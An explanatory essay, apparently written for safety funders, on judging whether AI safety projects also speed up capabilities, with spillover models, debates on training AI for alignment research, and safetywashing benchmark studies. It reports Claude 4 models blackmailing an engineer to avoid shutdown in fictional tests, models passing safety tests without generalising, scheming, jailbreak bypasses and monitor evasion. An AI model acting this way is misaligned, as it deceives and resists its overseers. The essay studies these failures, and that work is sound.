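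Spending follows a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research group, reports figures that imply Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure, four times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, it spends more than the Alignment Project's £27 million every day. Outside funders can do little to change A, but when A is small, each extra safety researcher contributes a larger share of the field's progress.

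B varies more between projects than it did in 2023 because companies now use AI agents to do research. A way of testing models for dangerous abilities may still have a B of 10% or less, but a method that makes research agents more reliable could easily reach 100%.

C has probably risen, as Christiano expected. The Institute for Progress notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. If governments and companies are preparing in more ways than before, each month is worth more. Nobody has measured C, so the 20 in this table is only a guess at the effect of a doubling.

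| Kind of project | A | B | C | Cost as a share of benefit | With the 30% correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical safety research, low inputs | 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% | 0.3% |
| Typical safety research, high inputs | 6% | 20% | 20 | 24% | 7% |
| Making AI agents more dependable | 6% | 100% | 20 | 120% | 36% |

For typical safety research, the spillover is worth reducing when that is easy, but it is rarely a reason to reject a good project. For work on agents, whether it is a reason depends on the correction. If AI-run research is starting to drive more of the progress, 30% may be too low.

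### What the pacing models add

Gan's paper on allocating computing power includes a version in which a fifth of safety computing also advances capabilities, which corresponds to a B of 20%. Suppose a developer raises safety research from 5% to 14.5% of its computing power and takes the difference from the computing that serves customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58.1% without spillover and to 58.7% with it, so the spillover cancels about 4% of the benefit. The effect is this small because, according to Gan's equations, the extra computing adds roughly six months' worth of ordinary safety research and brings the end of the takeoff period forward by only about six days.

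*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides a conversion that can help in judging other projects. Moving one more percentage point of computing power into capabilities research for the whole period brings the end forward by 0.11 months, or about three days. In the 75% scenario, this adds roughly 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

These small effects depend on the assumption that C is about 1. In Gan's model, time is useful only because it allows more safety research, so at the start of the takeoff period a month of delay is worth almost exactly as much as a month of safety research. If C were 10, because the world was also preparing in nine other ways, those six days would cancel about a third of the benefit.

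C could also be close to zero. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. In one pattern of behaviour, the leading company races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. If companies behaved this way, a spillover would mostly make the leader reach its stopping point sooner and wait there longer, which would do much less damage than a spillover when no company intends to stop.

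The productivity of safety research matters more than spillover in most of Gan's comparisons. In the paper on risk ceilings, he calculates how much different policies would reduce the chance of catastrophe from a starting point of 75%. The first three policies in this table delay development by up to a year, and the last causes no delay.

| Policy | Basic scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | A fifth of safety computing advances capabilities |
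|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing for customers and safety | 58.6 points | 15.3 points | 58.6 points |
| Year-long pause, with the freed computing going to safety | 54.8 points | 20.8 points | 48.7 points |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 10.5 points | Rises by 24.5 points | Rises by 23.9 points |
| More computing for safety, taken from customers | 29.1 points | 7.4 points | 27.7 points |

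Every policy loses most of its benefit if safety research is weak, but spillover seriously weakens only the risk ceiling. A ceiling slows development late, when every extra month with the existing system is dangerous, so it helps only if researchers use those months well. With spillover, the developer can't move much computing power into safety research without speeding up the development it is trying to slow.

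Gan's paper on allocating computing power seems to point the other way. He considers a regulator who must set the shares of computing before knowing how safety research works. In his main case, not knowing about spillover can raise risk by as much as 5.9 percentage points, and learning whether safety research is productive doesn't reduce that figure. But the increase is mostly a missed opportunity, because a regulator who knew that safety research also advanced capabilities could give it more computing and still meet the same limits on delay and lost services.

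A funder who can't set a company's computing budget has no such opportunity. If a project is only a quarter as good for safety as expected, the funder loses three-quarters of the benefit, while doubling B from 10% to 20% takes away at most another 10% on Christiano's original figures. Unless the project would plainly improve a company's main products, checking its safety benefit is a better use of a reviewer's time than refining the estimate of B.

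## Decide whether to make AI better at alignment research

Most alignment projects advance capabilities as a side effect. Some researchers now want to advance them deliberately, by training AI systems in skills that alignment research needs, such as philosophical argument and strategic judgement, so that the systems can take over much of the work. Applicants will admit that such a project makes AI more capable, so the funder has to judge whether it helps safety research much more than it helps everything else.

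### The case for doing it

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Redwood Research and Anthropic, gives the main argument for making AI better at alignment research. Once AI can reduce AI risks as well as human experts can, it might produce far more of this work than people do unaided, so it matters a lot whether this happens before or after AI gains its most dangerous abilities. Current training works best where answers are easy to check, so models are weaker at questions that people can settle only by argument, which are common in safety research. Cooper points out that there is no obvious reference class for AI more capable than any human, and that people might have to get some things right the first time.

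On a scale of general capability, let H be the level at which AI becomes good enough to take over alignment research, and D the level at which it becomes able and inclined to seize power. If H is 95 and D is 90, AI reaches D before it can take over the research. Training AI specifically in conceptual reasoning (arguing well about questions whose answers nobody can practically check) is meant to lower H. If H falls to 80 and D stays at 90, AI can take over alignment research ten points before it reaches D.

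Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny similarly think an AI that takes over alignment research has to be broadly aligned, good at AI research and development, and good at messy conceptual questions. Handing over is safer while models are less capable, so they suggest speeding up progress on the skills that alignment needs without pushing general capabilities too much. Wei Dai instead wants AI with enough strategic competence to help bring about a pause in AI development. He accepts that such a system would have to be aligned first, and that greater strategic competence could make things worse.

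Companies may not develop these skills on their own. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* explains that this research fellowship aims to improve skills that companies' ordinary training won't help much, or will even damage by teaching models to flatter. The subjects include theoretical alignment and decision theory. An earlier project update on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, describes a team that wanted AI assistants for research on acausal interactions, in which agents who can't communicate influence each other's choices by reasoning about one another.

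Philosophy may also be part of alignment. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that developers need AI that behaves well in dangerous situations after being trained only in safe ones. People will also have to extend their concepts to a world that AI has transformed, and will probably want AI's help.

### Whether the two kinds of research need the same skills

One critic of these plans finds that current AI is bad at capabilities research and alignment research for very similar reasons. In both fields, it judges evidence badly, struggles with messy concepts and is unreliable when nobody can check its answers. Fixing any of these weaknesses would probably speed up both. WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* is more sympathetic to the plans but similarly objects that their supporters haven't explained why better reasoning would favour safety.

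A researcher who helped build a decision theory dataset replied to the critic. In the reply's best example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 sometimes justified a choice in a decision theory problem by claiming that 0 is greater than 1. The researcher did not remember these models making such wild errors in other mathematical work. They could evidently do the arithmetic but failed to use it in an unfamiliar subject, and a few training examples might fix that without improving their mathematics at all. Similarly, one of the last speakers of Ainu could teach a model to debate ethics in Ainu without making it much better at debating ethics in English.

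The same researcher thinks that creativity, which capabilities research certainly needs, comes from a different kind of training. A company can generate a billion attempts at a mathematics problem and reward the one that contains a clever new idea and works. In philosophy, nobody could reliably pick out that attempt, so training would mostly reward noise or answers that fooled the grader. A company that wanted creative AI researchers would therefore do better to train them on problems with checkable answers.

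That applies more to inventing a method than to choosing one. A company deciding which idea deserves a month on its largest computers can't easily check the answer either. Even routine experiments depend on conceptual skill, because researchers often fail to measure what they think they are measuring. The critic worries in particular that improving AI's reasoning about questions without checkable answers would help it find promising research directions and design new kinds of model. Another commenter doubted that AI as good at philosophy as a human philosopher would make an advance comparable to the attention mechanism. Both views are plausible, and both sides think there is some overlap but disagree about how much.

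They also disagree about how much training on one kind of task improves performance on others. The critic notes that training on logic problems has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics, and that step-by-step prompting led to reasoning models. The researcher regards step-by-step reasoning and training models to follow instructions as exceptions. The researcher has often heard from capabilities researchers that a philosophy dataset is too different from customers' tasks to help models much with them, but this evidence is second-hand and concerns fairly small-scale training.

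They agree more about techniques, since both expect a new training technique to spread to other subjects, whatever its inventor used it for. The researcher therefore prefers to build datasets and tests, or to do the tedious work of adapting an existing technique to philosophy. For example, a funder could record philosophers' discussions for use in training. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) looks for a definition that could support limits on AI development, and it counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. That would be a sensible default for any proposal to invent a general method of training judgement.

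### Can an outsider help safety without helping capabilities?

The critic suspects supporters of believing three things that don't fit together:

- Outsiders can easily make AI much better at the skills that safety research needs.
- Those skills overlap with the ones that capabilities research needs.
- Companies have already found the easy ways to improve capabilities, so outsiders can't speed them up much.

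The research can be easy, the skills can overlap, and the company can still gain almost nothing, if the overlap is only partial. Suppose a model's philosophy score is the sum of a general ability, which companies have worked hard to raise, and a specific ability that nobody has worked on. Its AI research score is the sum of the same general ability and a different specific one. A project that adds 15 points to the neglected ability and half a point to the general one raises the philosophy score by 15.5 points and the AI research score by 0.5.

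The three claims conflict if the project works by raising the general ability. A method for teaching sound judgement wherever answers can't be checked would be a general improvement that companies badly want. If an outside group could easily find such a method, the easy gains were not gone. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, as Cameron D. (2026) argues in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, some problems have so many parts and connections to other subjects that a newcomer may find a useful approach even though specialists have thought about them for longer. The critic's objection therefore works against a general method but not against a set of decision theory problems.

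The researcher who defended the datasets thinks the small difference one person would make is a better reason than spillover to avoid working on general abilities, since companies already push these so hard. The main loss is then the good that the same person could have done on a neglected problem. The alternative also matters when deciding whether to give up a project because of its spillover. Suppose a project offers 100 units of safety benefit and its spillover cancels 24% of that, the pessimistic figure for typical safety research, leaving 76 units. A cleaner project with 60 units of benefit and a spillover of 6% is worth about 56, so choosing it to avoid the spillover would lose about 20 units.

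If the cleaner project also offered 100 units, it would win by 94 to 76. The critic makes roughly this argument. They aren't confident that training AI in alignment skills does more harm than good, but they call it a bad bet because other work looks just as promising and carries less risk. Their examples are studying mid-training (a stage between a model's main training and its final refinement) and stopping models from recognising when they are being tested. A commenter added that safety researchers will need computing power and access to models for almost any plan that relies on AI labour, and that securing these does less to speed up AI in general. That last suggestion looks strong, because a grant for computing time supports whichever safety work needs it without teaching the model anything.

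### Work that needs calendar time

If AI arrives sooner, some projects have less time. The critic mentions campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment technique, and developing technology to verify how countries and companies use their chips. Better AI won't necessarily make up for the lost time. The critic thinks having AI systems six months sooner would help an AI company a lot but would do little for a person trying to get a bill through Congress.

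Another commenter objected that this leaves out AI labour. If AI becomes good at safety research earlier, more of that research gets done before it is too late. The critic accepted that this could make up for much of the loss, though not in the work they find most exciting.

Whether a project like this does more good than harm depends on how much the AI speeds up safety research. Suppose a project makes AI useful for alignment research three months earlier but brings powerful AI forward by three days. If losing a day does as much harm as 20 days of safety research do good (again only a guess), the project has to add 60 days' worth of research to break even. It would add about 90 if the AI doubled the pace of safety research for those three months, but only 45 if the AI raised the pace by half, in which case the project would do net harm.

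### Skill or trust?

Those 90 days don't help if people can't rely on the results. The critic thinks a lack of trust will delay the handover more than a lack of skill. Current models can flatter users, mislead them and depart from the character their developers intended, and stranger forms of training may produce worse faults. Mistakes in alignment research are also hard to detect by experiment. But skill will probably improve as models become more capable, even without a special effort. If so, a project to improve conceptual reasoning does little to lower H.

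The researcher replied that today's models are aligned well enough for ordinary improvements to make them more useful. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful than Opus 4.1 for experimental alignment work. Even when misalignment is what limits a model's usefulness, fixing it often looks like ordinary product improvement, such as making it harder for the model to get a high score from a grader without doing the task.

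Whether to make AI better at alignment research depends largely on which failure people fear. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* starts from John Wentworth's argument that the most likely cause of catastrophe is "slop", meaning AI research that looks convincing but is wrong, rather than AI that schemes against people. If Wentworth is right, capabilities and alignment researchers want much the same thing, because a model that reasons better produces less slop. But if a model is scheming, better reasoning also makes it more effective at that.

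*A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) makes this its main objection. On this view, current AI systems are already somewhat misaligned, and poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from forming coherent plans against their developers. This weakness has little to do with whether they could succeed in taking over. Training away the weakness would lower D as well as H. If H falls from 95 to 80 while D falls from 90 to 75, the help still comes five points too late, and the danger arrives 15 points sooner.

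The supporters williawa is responding to already regarded scheming as "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines". They expect better conceptual reasoning to speed up safety work more than it helps scheming, but neither side has measured this.

The researcher who defended the datasets has a related worry about abilities that would help AI seize power but that companies have little reason to train, such as finding flaws in the measures that keep an untrusted AI under control. If no company is training such an ability, an outsider who trains it may add a lot to the danger, so neglect counts against the project.

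In such cases, it matters a lot exactly which skill the AI learns. A dataset that taught AI to lobby for a pause could help whoever had the best models, and the critic expects that to be companies that don't want a pause. The researcher would instead train AI to assess whether a pause is justified, which should help whichever side is right.

### What AI researchers can do now

AI is already good at alignment research when success is easy to measure. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported on AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This supports the view that current models are trustworthy enough for some real work, at least where people can check the outcome. It also weakens the case for training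 AI specifically for alignment research, because companies' ordinary training already produces skill at this sort of problem.

Most alignment research starts before anyone has defined and measured a failure to fix. One safety team built software for running AI through research tasks, but few of its own researchers used it. The software did well on narrow tasks with clear metrics, but most of the work on a project came before it had a metric to improve. The team spent most of its time thinking through threats, designing experiments and deciding what to do next.

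Baig, Joren and Benton tested this sort of judgement in August 2026 with a benchmark called TASTE. It contains 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and a model has to choose the proposal in each pair that experts preferred. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

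The gap between AI and people supports those who say that skill is missing as well as trust. The rerun also counts against the critic's expectation that more capable models will pick up the skill by themselves. But the test had only 92 pairs. A 60% score is about 55 correct choices, which random guessing would match or beat about one time in 25. The first result may therefore have been partly luck, and the apparent decline may not be real. A low score also doesn't show that training would raise it.

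The Conceptual Reasoning Index, by Cooper and colleagues, gives a more hopeful picture of AI's progress. It combines three tests, weighting the first at 60% and the other two at 20% each.

- In LMCA, a model rates arguments against a position, and its score depends on how closely it matches expert ratings. The dataset has 1,461 arguments on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk.
- ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't think that two things are likelier to be true together than one of them is alone.
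- DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict the model's behaviour, or in which it deals with near copies of itself.

Scores on LMCA have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Cooper and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 91, because expert ratings are noisy, and loosely expect scores to start levelling off near it in about a year.

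If ordinary progress will produce the improvement within a year, a special effort can bring it forward by at most a year, and probably less, which favours the critic. Supporters can reply that Claude Fable 5 beat Opus 5 on many other benchmarks but not on this one, so conceptual reasoning doesn't always improve with general ability. Matching someone's ratings of arguments is also easier than doing research. One person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments, so a high score partly shows that a model has learned to match her judgments. Experts who independently rated the same arguments agreed fairly well, but they used a detailed rubric, and nobody has one for judging which research ideas will matter in five years.

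DTBench is also relevant to the worry about scheming, because reasoning well about one's own copies could help copies of a misaligned model coordinate without communicating. Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of the questions correctly, so further training on similar problems would probably add little to either the benefit or the danger.

None of these tests compares what special training adds to safety with what it adds to everything else. WX Blog proposes checking whether improvements in reasoning come with harmful traits, for instance whether models that become more consistent also become more deceptive. A funder could pay for a small philosophy dataset, have someone train an open model on it, and test the model before and after on conceptual questions, AI research tasks, deception and finding flaws in control measures. If only the score on conceptual questions rose, this would be the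 kind of example the critic says would change their mind. A larger model might still apply the training more broadly to other subjects, so the funder would need to repeat the test on one before releasing the dataset to a leading company.

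## Test whether the project delivers safety

A project with little spillover is still a poor use of money if it doesn't make AI safer. An apparent safety gain may be ordinary progress in capability that the next model would have brought anyway. A real gain may not hold outside the team's own test, or in a stronger system. Even a lasting gain can do harm if people conclude that they no longer need other precautions.

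### The rule of minimal spillover

Suppose a team reports that its training method makes a chatbot answer more questions truthfully. The chatbot may have become more honest, or it may just know more. To tell such cases apart, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommends measuring every method on both the safety goal and something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy at recognising ordinary images. At a minimum, the method should improve the balance between the two. More cautious researchers should aim to raise safety while leaving general ability roughly unchanged.

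They reason that general ability will improve whatever safety researchers do, and that its effect on safety is mixed. A more capable system avoids more accidents but does more damage when misused. Safety research should therefore make systems safer than they would have become by default.

They think researchers can often achieve this by choosing a narrower goal. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty (reporting what one believes). Accuracy is a capability, so they recommend working on calibration and honesty.

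To help researchers examine their own projects, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a questionnaire called an x-risk sheet, where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. It has 15 questions:

1. How is the work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI?
2. Which hazards or failures does it address directly?
3. Which contributing factors, such as safety culture or the cost of safety features, does it affect indirectly?
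4. In what future situation could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life, or otherwise do a lot of good?
5. Are the results fragile, for instance because nobody has tried the method on leading models?
6. Is it implausible that a practical system could ever do this task much better than people?
7. Does the approach depend heavily on hand-built features, expert supervision or human reliability?
8. Does it cost a lot in intelligence, other general abilities or economic value?
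9. How does it improve safety more than general capabilities?
10. How might it speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer?
11. Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already work on?
12. Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions?
13. Among people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict this skill?
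14. Does it advance safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities?
15. What else about the work and existential risk needs explaining?

Researchers answer questions 5–8 and 11–14 by ticking a box if the answer is yes. A tick counts against the project, though not decisively.

Question 12 would have flagged RLHF, since it mentions both helpfulness and following instructions. Five months before ChatGPT came out, Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves warned that training language models on users' preferences would predictably make the models more capable, because users prefer smarter models.

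One of their completed sheets covers adversarial training, in which developers train an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. This lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, which is why the method does well on question 9 and also gets a tick on question 8. Most image classifiers in real use don't include it. A method can have minimal spillover because it makes the product worse, but then few companies will adopt it. A funder who applies the rule strictly may end up supporting safe methods that nobody uses.

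The sheet also relies on applicants to judge their own work. They have to state their reasoning, which a reviewer can then challenge, but an applicant who writes well can give a convincing answer to almost any of the questions.

### Measuring the overlap with capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika later joined a larger team that tried to settle such questions by measurement. The team's paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks don't.

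They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical exams and common sense. The models came from families such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, and ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.

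Then they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

A small invented example has five models, two capability tests and two safety tests. (A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions.)

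| Model | Maths | Reading | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 35 | 80 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 55 | 70 |

The maths and reading scores are equally spread out, so the capabilities score is their sum. This ranks the models, from weakest to strongest, as A, C, B, D, E. The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only D and E change places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. On jailbreaks, Σd² is 24 and the correlation is −20%. A company could therefore raise its truthfulness score just by training a bigger model and announce progress on safety, but it could not count on raising its jailbreak score the same way.

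Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They found that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
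| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text-based games | −46% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

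For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. With only 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 39% in one case out of 20, so the low figures are hard to tell apart from zero, though the high ones are not in doubt.

The problems in the bottom rows deserve a funder's attention because they will probably get worse unless someone works on them. More capable models flattered users more and contained more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The properties in the top rows should improve anyway as companies build larger models, so a grant to improve them would add less.

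Arguments about a subject didn't predict whether results on it would correlate with capability. Researchers give similar reasons for studying all kinds of resistance to hostile inputs. Yet scores on ANLI, a fixed set of questions that people wrote to fool older models, had an 82% correlation with capability, while resistance to computer-generated jailbreaks did not rise with capability.

Sometimes changing a metric's formula can separate safety from capability. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds a model's calibration error to a term that depends on its accuracy, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model is right. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence to its answers, while another is right 90% of the time and always assigns 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.09 compared with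 0.24. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 96% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20% for a measure that leaves out the accuracy term.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole study on models from 2025 and 2026. The closest substitute is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 through four safety tests for AI agents. It compared the results with scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA.

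Their results also depended on the choice of measure. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was unsafe. Overall skill at sorting the records correlated with MMLU at 0.71, but skill at recognising the harmless ones correlated at only 0.16. The benchmark's headline score had a worse fault, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

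AgentHarm gives a model a higher safety score the less of a harmful task it completes. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least knowledgeable models, received the highest safety score. An agent too weak to complete a harmful task can therefore look as safe as one that refuses to do it. A grant that made the weak agent more competent would then seem to have made it more dangerous.

Some safety properties were still worse in more capable models. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, more knowledgeable models tended to do so more often (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety).

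Wang and colleagues also found that a small sample can mislead. With seven models, two of their safety tests had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a clear trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The same caution applies to *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which covers only eight agents that operate phones. It reports that general capability correlated at 0.906 with one safety score but at 0.239 with a second, conditional score. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), computer-using agents that followed instructions better generally acted more safely too, though capability alone did not make them safe.

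Together, these newer results support the advice to check a benchmark before trusting it, but they don't show which of the 2024 correlations still hold.

### What correlations leave out

A correlation between safety scores and capability across models doesn't show what a research project causes. Developers who can afford the largest models can probably also afford the most safety training, so a safety score may rise with capability because earlier safety research worked. Ren and colleagues accept this, and would count a technique as a success if it made some safety property improve automatically with scale.

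In the paper's analysis of 27 base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, resistance to plainly harmful requests fell steeply as capability rose, with a correlation of −66%. Among chat models the correlation was −18%, presumably because developers' safety training had greatly weakened the link.

A researcher's choice of benchmark doesn't reveal the purpose of the research either. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and Ren and colleagues found a 78% correlation between scores on it and model capability. But its creators wanted it for experiments on how people can get reliable answers from AI that knows more than they do. Such an experiment can keep the model the same and measure whether the human judge reaches the truth more often, so a better result can't come from a more capable model.

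Ren and colleagues reply that people ignore rules for using a benchmark once it becomes popular. They criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on one part of a bias test, BBQ, as a sign of safety. The test's designers had included that part only for comparison, and scores on it have a 77% correlation with capability.

A funder can avoid most of this problem by comparing the same model before and after the project. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point of capability comes with six extra points of truthfulness. A project raises one model's truthfulness by ten points and its capability by one. The capability gain accounts for six of those ten points, so the project's own contribution is four. In general, the contribution is ΔS − m × ΔC, where ΔS and ΔC are the changes in safety and capability and m is the usual gain in safety per point of capability.

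### Christiano's case against a strict rule

Christiano argued with Hendrycks about minimal spillover soon after ChatGPT's release. Christiano thought that avoiding all safety work that improves capabilities would mean giving up realistic approaches for small delays. He argued that machine-learning researchers make progress mostly by solving problems that exist now, which also makes products more valuable. He gave robustness as an example, because unreliability keeps AI out of many applications.

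Hendrycks answered that many subjects have no such spillover, including most research on adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and honesty. He agreed that the underlying goal is a better balance between safety and capabilities, but doubted that people can pursue it directly, because researchers have strong incentives to build more powerful systems and are good at persuading themselves that doing so will help safety. They would find it harder to justify breaking a rule against measurable spillover.

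Christiano would rather have ten units of safety progress and one unit of capabilities progress than one unit of safety progress alone, where each unit takes the same amount of labour to discover. The first option is better as long as one unit of capabilities progress does less harm than nine units of safety progress do good. By the figures he gave later in 2023, a unit of capabilities progress cancels between 0.1 and 1 unit of safety progress, so the first option is at least nine times as valuable as the second.

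Hendrycks and Christiano also meant different things by capabilities. Hendrycks counted general abilities such as reasoning and planning, and thought the effect of making AI easier to sell was very small by comparison. Christiano counted commercial value, so he thought work on honesty does have spillover, because companies hold products back when their models confidently state falsehoods. The choice of definition can change which projects pass the rule. For example, the training that produced InstructGPT made the model far more pleasant to use but taught it little, so a reviewer who checked only its scores on knowledge tests might have approved the project as having minimal spillover.

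Christiano is more convincing about which projects are worth doing, but Hendrycks's worry about self-deception is a good reason to keep measuring. An outside funder can treat spillover as one downside among several and have someone independent estimate it. A strict rule makes more sense for a team inside an AI company, because its employer profits from every generous estimate. Christiano was more sympathetic to a narrower rule against building bigger models sooner to study their dangers. Such work aims directly at capabilities, and safety researchers can usually wait until the models exist.

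### Does the gain hold outside the test?

A model can learn to pass a safety test without becoming much safer. The clearest evidence is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes work at Anthropic on a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

To fix this, the researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the transcripts in which the AI behaved well. They then tried versions in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning. Finally, they tried quite different conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

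| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The methods in the last two rows do equally well on the test, though their costs differ. But Anthropic also has an automated audit that looks for misbehaviour in many other situations. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, whereas the model trained to give advice did better. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5,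 which had no such training.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original fault to a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, so a model using tools on its own relied on what it had learned about AI from general text, including science fiction. They found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

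Some alignment training carries over to new situations, but how well it does so depends heavily on how the training data is prepared. Before training on the advice conversations, the researchers had Claude rewrite its answers to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. When they left out that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of about 1%. They found their best methods by trying many versions of the data, so a funder shouldn't assume that the training in a new proposal will generalise as well.

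Before the work starts, the funder can ask someone outside the team to prepare a second test, using situations that differ from the training data, and to keep it secret until the end. If misbehaviour falls from 20% to 1% on the team's test but only from 20% to 18% on the secret test, the project has mostly taught the model to recognise the team's test.

It is harder to find out whether a method will work on systems that don't exist yet, but a team can at least try it on models of several sizes. If it lowers the rate of misbehaviour by 30 percentage points in a small model, 20 in a medium one and 10 in a large one, there is little reason to expect much from it in the next generation. A steady effect would be more reassuring, but it wouldn't guarantee that the method will keep working, because a stronger model may have abilities that none of the tested ones had, such as telling when it is being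 watched.

### How good results create false confidence

Guest and colleagues describe three ways in which alignment work can produce a false sense of security.

The people deciding whether to release a system may think it is better aligned than it is. Raters made this mistake about the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object, and a capable model might behave well during training so that its developers release it. Developers can also overrate their defences against misuse. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after internet trolls got it to post abuse. Defences have improved a lot since then, but a large improvement can make them look stronger than they are. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Institute's testers took minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules and several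 hours for a later model, roughly 40 times as long. They could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

People may also draw too broad a conclusion from a method that works on present systems. If it makes today's risks very low, governments may decide that AI is generally safe and drop plans for rules they will need later. Good results from monitoring could mislead people in the same way. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute draw on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will catch less if later models no longer need to write their reasoning out. Good results on today's models would then justify less confidence in the monitor each year, even if nobody changed it.

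Finally, companies may present work as safety research mainly to look responsible, which can help them avoid regulation or boycotts. Ren and colleagues add two sources of safetywashing that don't require a company to mislead anyone. People tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. Applicants also describe capabilities work in terms of safety because that is what grantmakers pay for, which makes funders partly responsible for the problem.

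However, the accusation of "safetywashing" is easy to misuse. Unlike a factory's emissions, AI safety has no agreed measure, so critics can apply the word to any approach they dislike. A critic who uses it should show that the claimed safety gain disappears after accounting for capability, or that the gain doesn't apply to the hazard in question.

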